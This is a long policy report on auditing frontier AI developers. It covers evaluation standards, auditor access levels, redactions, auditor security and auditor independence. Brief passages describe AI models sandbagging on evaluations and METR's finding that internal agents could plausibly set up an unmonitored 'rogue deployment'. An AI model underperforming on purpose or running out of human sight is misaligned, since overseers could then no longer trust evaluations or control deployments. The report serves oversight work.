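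NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's goals. This might suit the benefits office better than a general benchmark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring "uplift", which is how much AI improves a person's ability to do something compared with, say, an internet search. ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.) NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts intended to speed up the work of standards bodies. One covers public documentation of AI systems, and another is to cover testing and evaluation.

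| Document | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluations (NIST AI 800-2) | Draft, January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| Statistical models for benchmarks (NIST AI 800-3) | Published, February 2026 |
| International Network's advice to outside evaluators | Published, July 2026 |
| Zero draft on testing and evaluation | Outline, July 2025 |
| Zero draft on public documentation | Draft, July 2026; comments closed on 16 September |
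| TEVV-Athlon (NIST AI 200-2) | Draft, August 2026; comments closed on 6 October |
| Uplift (NIST SP 2400-801) | Draft, 24 November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is further along in one respect, because developers who sign it commit to requirements for the quality of their evaluations. The International Network notes that an appendix requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the score reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test, while external validity means the result also holds outside the test. An auditor can use these requirements as criteria, though somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough. CEN and CENELEC have not yet finished the harmonised standards for high-risk applications.

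The gaps are largest where auditors of frontier models most need guidance. The International Network's document leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, the testing programme with exclusive data, will begin with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In November 2025, NIST (2025) listed how to measure uncertainty among the unfinished parts of CoRIx, its method for scoring AI systems. None of these publications gives a level of risk at which a frontier model should fail an audit.

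### Starting before the standards are finished

Opponents of early certification can quote the government's own experts at CAISI, who acknowledged when they published their benchmark draft that consistent practices for valid, transparent and repeatable evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". An official certificate would suggest that auditors share a settled method, so customers might trust a finding that another competent auditor would have reversed.

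Supporters of early certification answer that an auditor can check processes and commitments without a settled measure of safety. For example, an auditor can use existing methods to check the developer that promised safeguards for models capable of serious cyberattacks. The auditor can establish from release records, logs and interviews whether the developer ran its tests before the release, tested the version it released, and added the safeguards when a model crossed the threshold.

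The auditor must also ask whether the tests could have detected the capability, because a developer that tests badly may never find a model that triggers its promise. She can check whether the developer ran repeated trials, stated the uncertainty, kept the final test questions separate and saved the logs. It is harder to judge whether the practice attacks resemble real ones, and competent specialists may disagree. She also cannot determine from the published standards whether the developer set its threshold at a safe level. An auditor can therefore check whether a developer kept its promise to test and can partly assess the quality of the tests, but cannot yet certify that the model is safe.

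New York's experience also weakens the case for waiting. Local Law 144 had an exact formula, which the city took from long-standing federal guidelines on employee selection, and the calculation takes a few minutes. The law had problems because employers decided whether it covered them, had a reason to hide low ratios, and faced a department that rarely noticed mistakes. Several more years of work on the formula would not have solved any of these problems. The legislature could have reduced them by defining the covered tools by their purpose, requiring employers to send every audit to one public register, and setting a pass mark. Wright and colleagues recommend similar changes.

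Legislators who want frontier audits now could require each developer to publish commitments specific enough for an auditor to check, with named tests, dates and thresholds. They could also require the auditor to report separately on whether the developer kept those commitments and whether its tests were sound. To assess the tests, the auditor could use NIST's drafts if the report named the version, much as Singapore's accreditor began work from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006. Where no criterion exists, such as for whether a threshold is safe, the report should give the auditor's reasoned judgement or state that the audit did not cover the question.

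## How much an auditor must be allowed to see

An auditor needs the release records and logs, which ordinary customers never see, to find out whether a developer tested a model before releasing it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier AI still had only a customer's access in December 2025. They could test the public product, but had to rely on the developer's own statements for almost everything else.

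### What each kind of access adds

Suppose again that a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, and reports that its newest model cannot.

An auditor might begin with black-box access, which means sending requests to the public product and reading the answers. Without it, she could not tell whether the product refuses to write an attack program, because the company's documents describe only what the product should do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. This access gives concrete evidence about the system, works on any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

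An auditor cannot tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the ability to answer or a filter stopped it. She therefore needs a version with the safeguards removed, ideally a "helpful-only" model that tries to answer even harmful requests. Without one, she cannot estimate how much damage the model could do if an attacker got past the safeguards.

Even an unprotected model might fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. From the answers alone, such a model looks just like one that cannot do the task. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal signals, can train the model further on solved hacking tasks and see whether the ability appears. She can also study its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If neither method turns up the ability, the developer's claim is stronger, though still not proved. (Gray-box access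 lies between the two, and gives the auditor some of this internal information.)

An auditor can use training data to check whether the model was trained on the test questions, and records of computing use to detect a hidden training run. For example, a company with 100,000 chips could do 9 million chip-days of work in 90 days. If its records account for only 7.8 million, the missing 1.2 million would be enough to run 30,000 chips for 40 days. The chips may have been idle, but without records of those chip-days an auditor could not rule out a secret training run.

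Finally, the auditor has to talk to the staff. A release checklist may show that the security team approved the model, but not that a manager had refused the team's request for another week. Without interviews, an auditor cannot conclude that the people who signed the checklist were free to say no.

An outsider can sometimes get a model's weights without the developer's help. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists 15 of its evaluation reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The three it produced without any company involvement were all on DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. But downloading a model does not give an auditor access to the company's records or staff.

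*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only query a model cannot audit it rigorously. The argument is most persuasive for claims that a model cannot do something, because a refusal or a failed attempt proves little. Less access may be enough for a claim about what a system does in ordinary use. The auditor of the hiring model, for example, needed the logs to find the missing women but did not need the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an auditor needs more than queries, so the two papers conflict less than they might seem to.

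Later work supports Casper and colleagues on at least one point. In early 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents that AI companies used internally could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without any human knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so. Tests of public products could not have supported this conclusion, because it concerned models that the public could not use. The exercise is weaker evidence on whether auditors need the weights. A better test would give two teams different access to the same model and compare their findings.

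### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need a quick way to learn how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. An auditor at each level also gets all the access granted at the levels below.

| Level | Duration | Access | Depth of the work | What the auditor takes on trust | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Private tests of dangerous capabilities, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | The auditor found no glaring problems in this system |
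| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Gray-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; records of computing, incidents and decisions; staff from several departments | Repeats some of the company's tests, looks for sandbagging, confirms that the audited model is the one in use | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor would probably have noticed negligence or cherry-picked results in the areas examined |
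| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; all relevant staff | Monitors continuously and reviews major decisions as the company makes them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The conclusion is highly likely to be true, and most concealment would come to light |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs of the whole infrastructure; buildings and hardware at short notice | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, dismantling of sample hardware | Only that nobody has a completely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | The conclusion holds even if a rich and determined company tries to cheat |

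At AAL-1, the auditor in the cyberattack example could report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of attack. At AAL-2, she could add that she had repeated the developer's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule. At AAL-3, she could say that the developer had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues think that governments might one day need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

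An auditor at AAL-2 still has to trust the company more than it may seem. Suppose a company made 200 release decisions in a year and broke its own rules in five of them. An auditor who examines 20 decisions at random has a 59% chance of missing all five. She is more likely to find a violation if she picks the riskiest releases, but then she depends on the company's description of which ones were risky.

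Higher levels also cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for the largest developers but not for a start-up.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because evaluators have already worked at that level, so developers cannot claim it is impossible. For the companies closest to the state of the art, it recommends moving to AAL-2 soon, since the newest capabilities are the least understood and an AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements. For example, it suggests that AAL-2 could apply to any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best available at the time. It does not otherwise specify which developers need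 which level. In January 2026, the paper predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods.

AAL-3 looked very difficult to Brundage and colleagues, and AAL-4 looked infeasible. At these levels an auditor must establish that the company has shown her everything, and even a tiny omission can matter. An engineer can switch off a safety feature with one small change or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors would need reliable accounts of all the company's computing and ways to monitor it constantly without making theft easier. For AAL-4 they would also need hardware that can prove which programs it has run. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

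### How far outside assessments have reached

Most tests before a model's release have been short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects testing dates from developers' and evaluators' own documents.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks from first access to release |
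| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access a week before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | Eight days |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) interprets the EU's code of practice to mean that at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. Only the GPT-5 evaluation lasted that long. A week is enough to run prepared tests but leaves little time to try more difficult prompts or investigate a strange result. The paper also describes AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that recommends showing evaluators the developer's own test results and information about the model's training and known weaknesses.

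Reviews of companies' risk reports have gone deeper. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other material. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

This kind of access did not guarantee a favourable review. In May 2026, METR judged that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and other problems. Outsiders could have criticised the sample size without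 inside information, but they would have needed it to judge how much the argument depended on the sample.

The most detailed published case so far is METR's study, from August to October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. The team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on staffing and computing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

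This assessment resembled AAL-2 in its length and its use of interviews, but it addressed one question about the company, and METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

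Anthropic has since let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic may require them to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

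Accenture's evaluators will have similar access, but the details are unsettled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic could therefore narrow the access next year without breaking any rule, and another developer could use the same terms for much more limited access.

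### Theft, trade secrets and delay

Developers have good reasons to limit access, the most serious being that nobody can recall stolen weights. But an auditor seldom needs to take the weights away. She can work in a secure room at the company, on a computer that the company monitors, or send her tests to a secure enclave, hardware that keeps data sealed during a computation. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried an enclave with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For the largest models, auditors will probably have to rely on secure rooms for now.

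The auditor also has to keep its tests secret, because a developer that can watch them can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the audited company cannot observe, and a promise from the company not to keep the questions or train on them. An auditor can also plant distinctive text among the questions and check later whether a new model has learned it.

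Trade secrets raise a different problem, since an auditor who visits several developers could carry one company's ideas to another. Companies negotiating a merger address this with "clean teams", who may read a rival's documents but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give an unfair advantage. An audit firm could similarly let two or three people read the most sensitive files on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement, while colleagues examine other parts of the company. Contracts can make the firm pay for a leak, and a professional body could expel the person responsible. Vetting staff beforehand is still better, because a penalty does not make the information secret again.

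Some limits come from the law. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and privacy law restricts access to some datasets. A confidentiality agreement cannot remove these limits, so the audit firm has to choose its team accordingly.

A developer that releases a model every two months would object to waiting four weeks each time, but an auditor need not start over with each release. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they occur, and monitoring daily changes automatically. Evaluators who already work inside the company can follow a model during training, which should leave less to do just before launch.

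Any of these objections can also serve as an excuse. If the developer in the cyberattack example said that its test logs were too sensitive even for a secure room, the auditor could not tell whether it was protecting a secret or hiding a failed test. Brundage and colleagues propose quick, independent mediation of such disputes. If a company still refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, that is, to treat the refusal as evidence against the company.

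### What the public can read afterwards

An auditor may see everything she needs and still be unable to publish it, but redactions can be harmless. METR (2026) found five redactions when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Four were labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that publishing the passages would have hurt Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. Readers had some reason to trust the redactions because an outsider had read the redacted text.

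A more troubling case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That right should be standard, because readers cannot allow for redactions they don't know about.

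A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. The Anthropic report that METR criticised in May contained no redactions on which Anthropic had requested comment, but it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. An auditor's report should therefore list the important evidence that readers cannot check, whether or not it was redacted.

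Anthropic believes that when it cannot publish information, evaluators with deep access can give the public reasoned conclusions instead. The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that this is enough, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. METR's experience supports this worry. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Readers lose little by not seeing the bank statements behind an accountant's opinion on a company's cash, because other accountants would probably agree with it. When experts disagree, withholding the evidence prevents readers from learning that another expert would have reached a different conclusion.

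Publishing the full audit report would give rivals and attackers too much information, so someone other than the public has to read it. Brundage and colleagues propose sending it to the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators, while the company publishes a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes about redactions. A second auditor could also read the same evidence and state publicly whether she agrees with the first. This would expose confidential information to a few more people, but it would partly address Cotra's concern.

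### Checking the auditor's own security

Sharing a developer's secrets with an outsider creates another place from which they can be stolen. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

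An audit firm that holds documents from several developers is an attractive target, because one successful attack could expose all of the documents.

Anyone who certifies auditors should therefore check their security as well as their skill, and the check should be stricter for auditors who will have more access. A firm that only queries public products needs little more than ordinary precautions. Before a firm takes internal documents back to its own office, a certifier should test its network, inspect how it stores files and confirm that it has vetted its staff. A firm that will handle model weights needs an even stricter check, even if it works only on the developer's premises. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would be a useful start, but it covers how a firm manages information security and does not show that its computers could withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

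Developers could check auditors' security themselves, and they currently have good reason to. But an auditor would then have to satisfy each developer separately, and a company could use the check to exclude a firm whose last report it disliked. A shared check by an independent certifier would make such exclusion harder, but small specialist firms may struggle to afford it. Secure rooms can help them, because a firm that reads everything on the developer's premises and takes away only approved notes has much less to protect.

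## Whether an auditor paid by the auditee can be independent

If a developer dislikes an auditor's report, it can hire another firm the next year without needing a security check to get rid of the auditor. The auditor knows this when she writes the report.

### What a strict report costs the auditor

Suppose the firm that audits the hiring software makes a profit of $20,000 a year from this client and expects to keep the client for four more years, so the relationship is worth $80,000. Its auditor has found the 400 missing women and must decide whether to fail the model. If failing it raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, a strict report costs the firm $32,000 on average. If there is a 2% chance that someone later discovers the problem, and discovery would cost the firm $100,000 in fines and lost business, a lenient report costs $2,000 on average. An honest firm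 will fail the model anyway, but it gives up $30,000 on average by doing so, and over the years it will tend to lose clients to less honest rivals.

Three remedies would change this calculation. If a regulator rechecked one audit in five and always spotted leniency, the expected cost of leniency would rise to $20,000. If the law made the client change auditors after one more year, a strict report would cost the firm only $8,000. If someone other than the client chose the auditor, a strict report would cost the firm nothing. A ban on fees that depend on the audit's result would not change the calculation, because the pressure to be lenient comes from wanting next year's contract.

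Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants to keep the client may sincerely come to agree with the engineer that the 400 applications were incomplete.

### Money, jobs, reports and ideas

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade. The highest goes to auditors who can enforce their access rights and are appointed and paid by someone other than the auditee. Most third-party audits of algorithms are one grade below the top because the auditee pays.

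Auditors often have financial ties to their clients beyond the audit fee. An audit firm may also sell consulting to its client, and its staff may own shares in the client. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts in frontier AI hold equity in frontier developers. They want public registers of conflicts of interest and restrictions on selling other services to audit clients. They also worry about firms that earn too much of their revenue from one client, which is hard for a specialist to avoid. A firm with three equal clients gets a third of its revenue from each, and would depend less on them if it also worked for banks or hospitals.

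An auditor who owns no shares in the developer may still hope to work there, since the developer can probably pay her far more than an audit firm can. That gives her a reason to be agreeable even if her employer would be happy to lose the client.

The client may also delay, redact or decline to publish the auditor's report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that legislators let verifiers report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information from them.

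Auditors' opinions can also compromise their independence. Many evaluators trained with the developers' staff and share their assumptions about which risks are serious. Others may already believe that the companies are reckless. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* says that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

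When auditors use AI tools, their errors may not be statistically independent of the developer's. Suppose the developer's checking system and the auditor's each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults will get past both. If both systems run on the same model and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% will. An auditor with no financial ties to the developer could therefore still miss many of the same faults.

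### The experiment in Gujarat

The best field evidence on auditors' pay comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 its High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 of these plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

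The existing system already had safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

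The researchers put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new arrangement:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
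4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants that still chose and paid their own auditors. For airborne particles, these auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

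In the second year, 15 firms worked under both the old arrangement and the new scheme. Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms reported more pollution at plants that did not choose or pay them, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. In Gujarat, at least, much of the bias went away when the incentives changed, although some psychologists argue that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

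The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for exceeding a limit slightly, but did so in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report would expose them to severe penalties. An honest AI audit may likewise change little if nobody penalises the developer for what it reveals.

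The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this change helped, but other things could have changed at the same time. Two years may also have been too short for the engineers and auditors to start colluding.

Gujarat's regulator acted on the results. It approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academics in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with prompting the reform.

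### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

The hiring audit is quite like a pollution audit. A second auditor could recount the applicants and get either 0.79 or 0.87, and a regulator could pay the first auditor according to whether the first figure was correct. A judgement about whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate cannot be checked in this way. If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with a second opinion, the auditors would have a reason to guess what the second auditor thought.

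The number of auditors also matters. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, but a regulator might find only a handful that could audit a frontier developer. A new auditor has to learn how the company works, so using a different firm every year would waste a lot of effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where this learning takes a lot of work.

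The incentive to please a paying client probably does carry over to matters of judgement. Strobl and Xia compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A credit rating is an opinion about an uncertain future, so it is a closer parallel to a frontier AI audit than a measurement of chimney emissions is.

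### Enron and the auditors' auditor

The need to protect their reputation does not always keep auditors honest, even though an audit is worth little if nobody believes the auditor. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had an excellent reputation. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron was hiding debts and losses in partnerships that it kept out of its accounts, and Andersen approved the accounts. When Carl Bass, a partner in Andersen's technical group, objected to some of the accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the work.

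Enron cut nearly $600 million from its past profits in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy a month later. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Enron's fees were less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended on those fees far more than the firm did. A limit on the share of revenue a firm may earn from one client would not have caught that dependence. A similar limit for AI auditors should therefore apply to the office or team as well as the whole firm.

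Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor instead of the managers, and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years. If someone on the audit team becomes a company's chief executive or chief financial officer, the audit firm generally cannot audit that company for a year.

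The Act also created the PCAOB to register audit firms, inspect their work and punish them. A compulsory fee on listed companies funds the PCAOB, but each company still pays its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, which Congress did not require.

Inspections seem to have improved audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, based on whether the auditors' countries admitted PCAOB inspectors. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted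 the figures more. Neither result shows directly that inspections prevented fraud.

In 46% of the audits that PCAOB inspectors reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor still had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. People whom KPMG had hired from the PCAOB helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and the SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. If a government sets up inspections of AI auditors, it should restrict inspectors' moves to the firms they inspect.

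### Breast implants and announced visits

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required a notified body to check the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The certifier announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants or examined PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying too little medical silicone. French officials discovered the fraud during an inspection in 2010.

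In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that they did have to act on signs that a device might break the rules. A Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. By then the EU had tightened its supervision of notified bodies and adopted new rules on medical devices, which require notified bodies to visit unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

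The certifier's fee was only part of the problem. Even an auditor with no interest in pleasing PIP could have missed the fraud if it always announced its visits. The AI equivalent of a surprise visit might be to test the live product without telling the developer which account belongs to the auditor. In the benefits office, such a test at a busy time could have revealed the switch to a cheaper model.

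### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act lets large platforms choose and pay their own auditors but sets stricter rules on independence than the American AI laws. An auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

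The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. In many of them, the auditors gave a negative overall opinion, because under the European Commission's rules a platform that fails a single duty fails overall. Auditors will therefore sometimes fail the companies that pay them, at least when the duties are specific and a regulator will read the report. But the Act's broadest duty, to assess and reduce risks to society, has no agreed benchmark, and auditors relied heavily on definitions the platforms supplied. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating.

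Nobody seems to have rechecked a random sample of these audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The negative opinions show that the auditors reported some failures, but not how many they missed.

### What California and Illinois adopted

| Remedy | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees that depend on the result | Yes for IVOs; only a general independence rule for other registered auditors | Yes |
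| Cooling-off period | 12 months for people who move from a relevant job at the client to the audit team; none in the other direction | None |
| Rotation of auditors | No | No |
| Assignment by a regulator | No | No |
| Pooled funding of audits | No | No |
| Routine re-audits | No; the agency may investigate complaints | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers at the audit firm | Yes | None in the Act, which protects the developer's safety staff |
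| Penalties for auditors | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | None; penalties fall on the developer |

Both states have banned the crudest way of buying a result but still let the company choose its auditor every year. Illinois requires more disclosure. Under its Act, the audit report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how the firm manages conflicts. In California, SB 813 requires IVOs to report each year on any changes in their funding that affect their independence.

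The August 2026 amendments to California's registry law, AB 1405, added a ban on auditors reviewing their own work and a rule on the team's skills, but they also made the law less strict in some ways. The versions that CalMatters reproduces show that legislators removed the one-year wait before an auditor could join a client, the rules on when an auditor may disclose confidential information, and an explicit ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report.

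The final law also narrowed two rules in the 2025 bill. The bill barred an auditor from having any financial interest in the client apart from the fee, while the final law bars only interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. The bill also barred an auditor from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The final rule applies only to individuals who held a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, whatever the audit covers.

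The one-year wait may have been easy to attack because it needed an express exception from California's law against non-compete agreements. The final law forbids job talks only during the audit, and a developer's hint of a future job would be hard to prove.

The first draft of AB 1405 would also have prevented an auditor from auditing the same company more than once, according to an April 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill's author apparently had not intended this rotation rule and removed it.

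### Which remedies suit AI

Legislators could restore California's cooling-off period without creating a new institution. But the field is small, and an engineer who cannot return to a developer for a year may decide never to become an auditor. Barring auditors only from the companies they have audited would deter fewer people than barring them from all developers.

Rotation gives auditors less reason to please a client in the hope of another contract, but auditors in Gujarat still filed false reports under a three-year limit. A firm that must leave one client can use its reputation for leniency to find another. A new auditor may also need most of the first year to understand a frontier developer. Rotation therefore seems a weak remedy unless someone other than the auditee chooses the replacement.

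Even if the company kept choosing its auditor, re-audits would raise the chance that someone discovers a lenient report, but they depend on good records. California requires auditors to keep the basis for their results for ten years. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying for security reasons, so a second auditor there might have to go to the developer to see the evidence. A state could still recheck a few audits each year, as long as it had the right to send someone to the developer.

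Whistleblower protection also makes discovery more likely. In California, a junior auditor who saw her manager soften a finding could report it without losing her job, and Illinois could easily copy this rule.

Liability means an auditor loses more money if its poor work is discovered. But a firm with $2 million in assets cannot pay for a $1 billion accident, and the threat of such a claim might drive small specialists out of the market. Fines or suspension for an audit that ignored obvious evidence would be easier to apply than liability for every accident that follows a favourable report.

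Assigning auditors and paying them from a pooled fund come closest to solving the problem, because the company then neither chooses its auditor nor pays it directly. Illinois already charges each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering the Act, and could collect audit fees the same way. If an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of the four assurance levels, cost $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, six developers would together need to pay $3.6 million a year into the fund.

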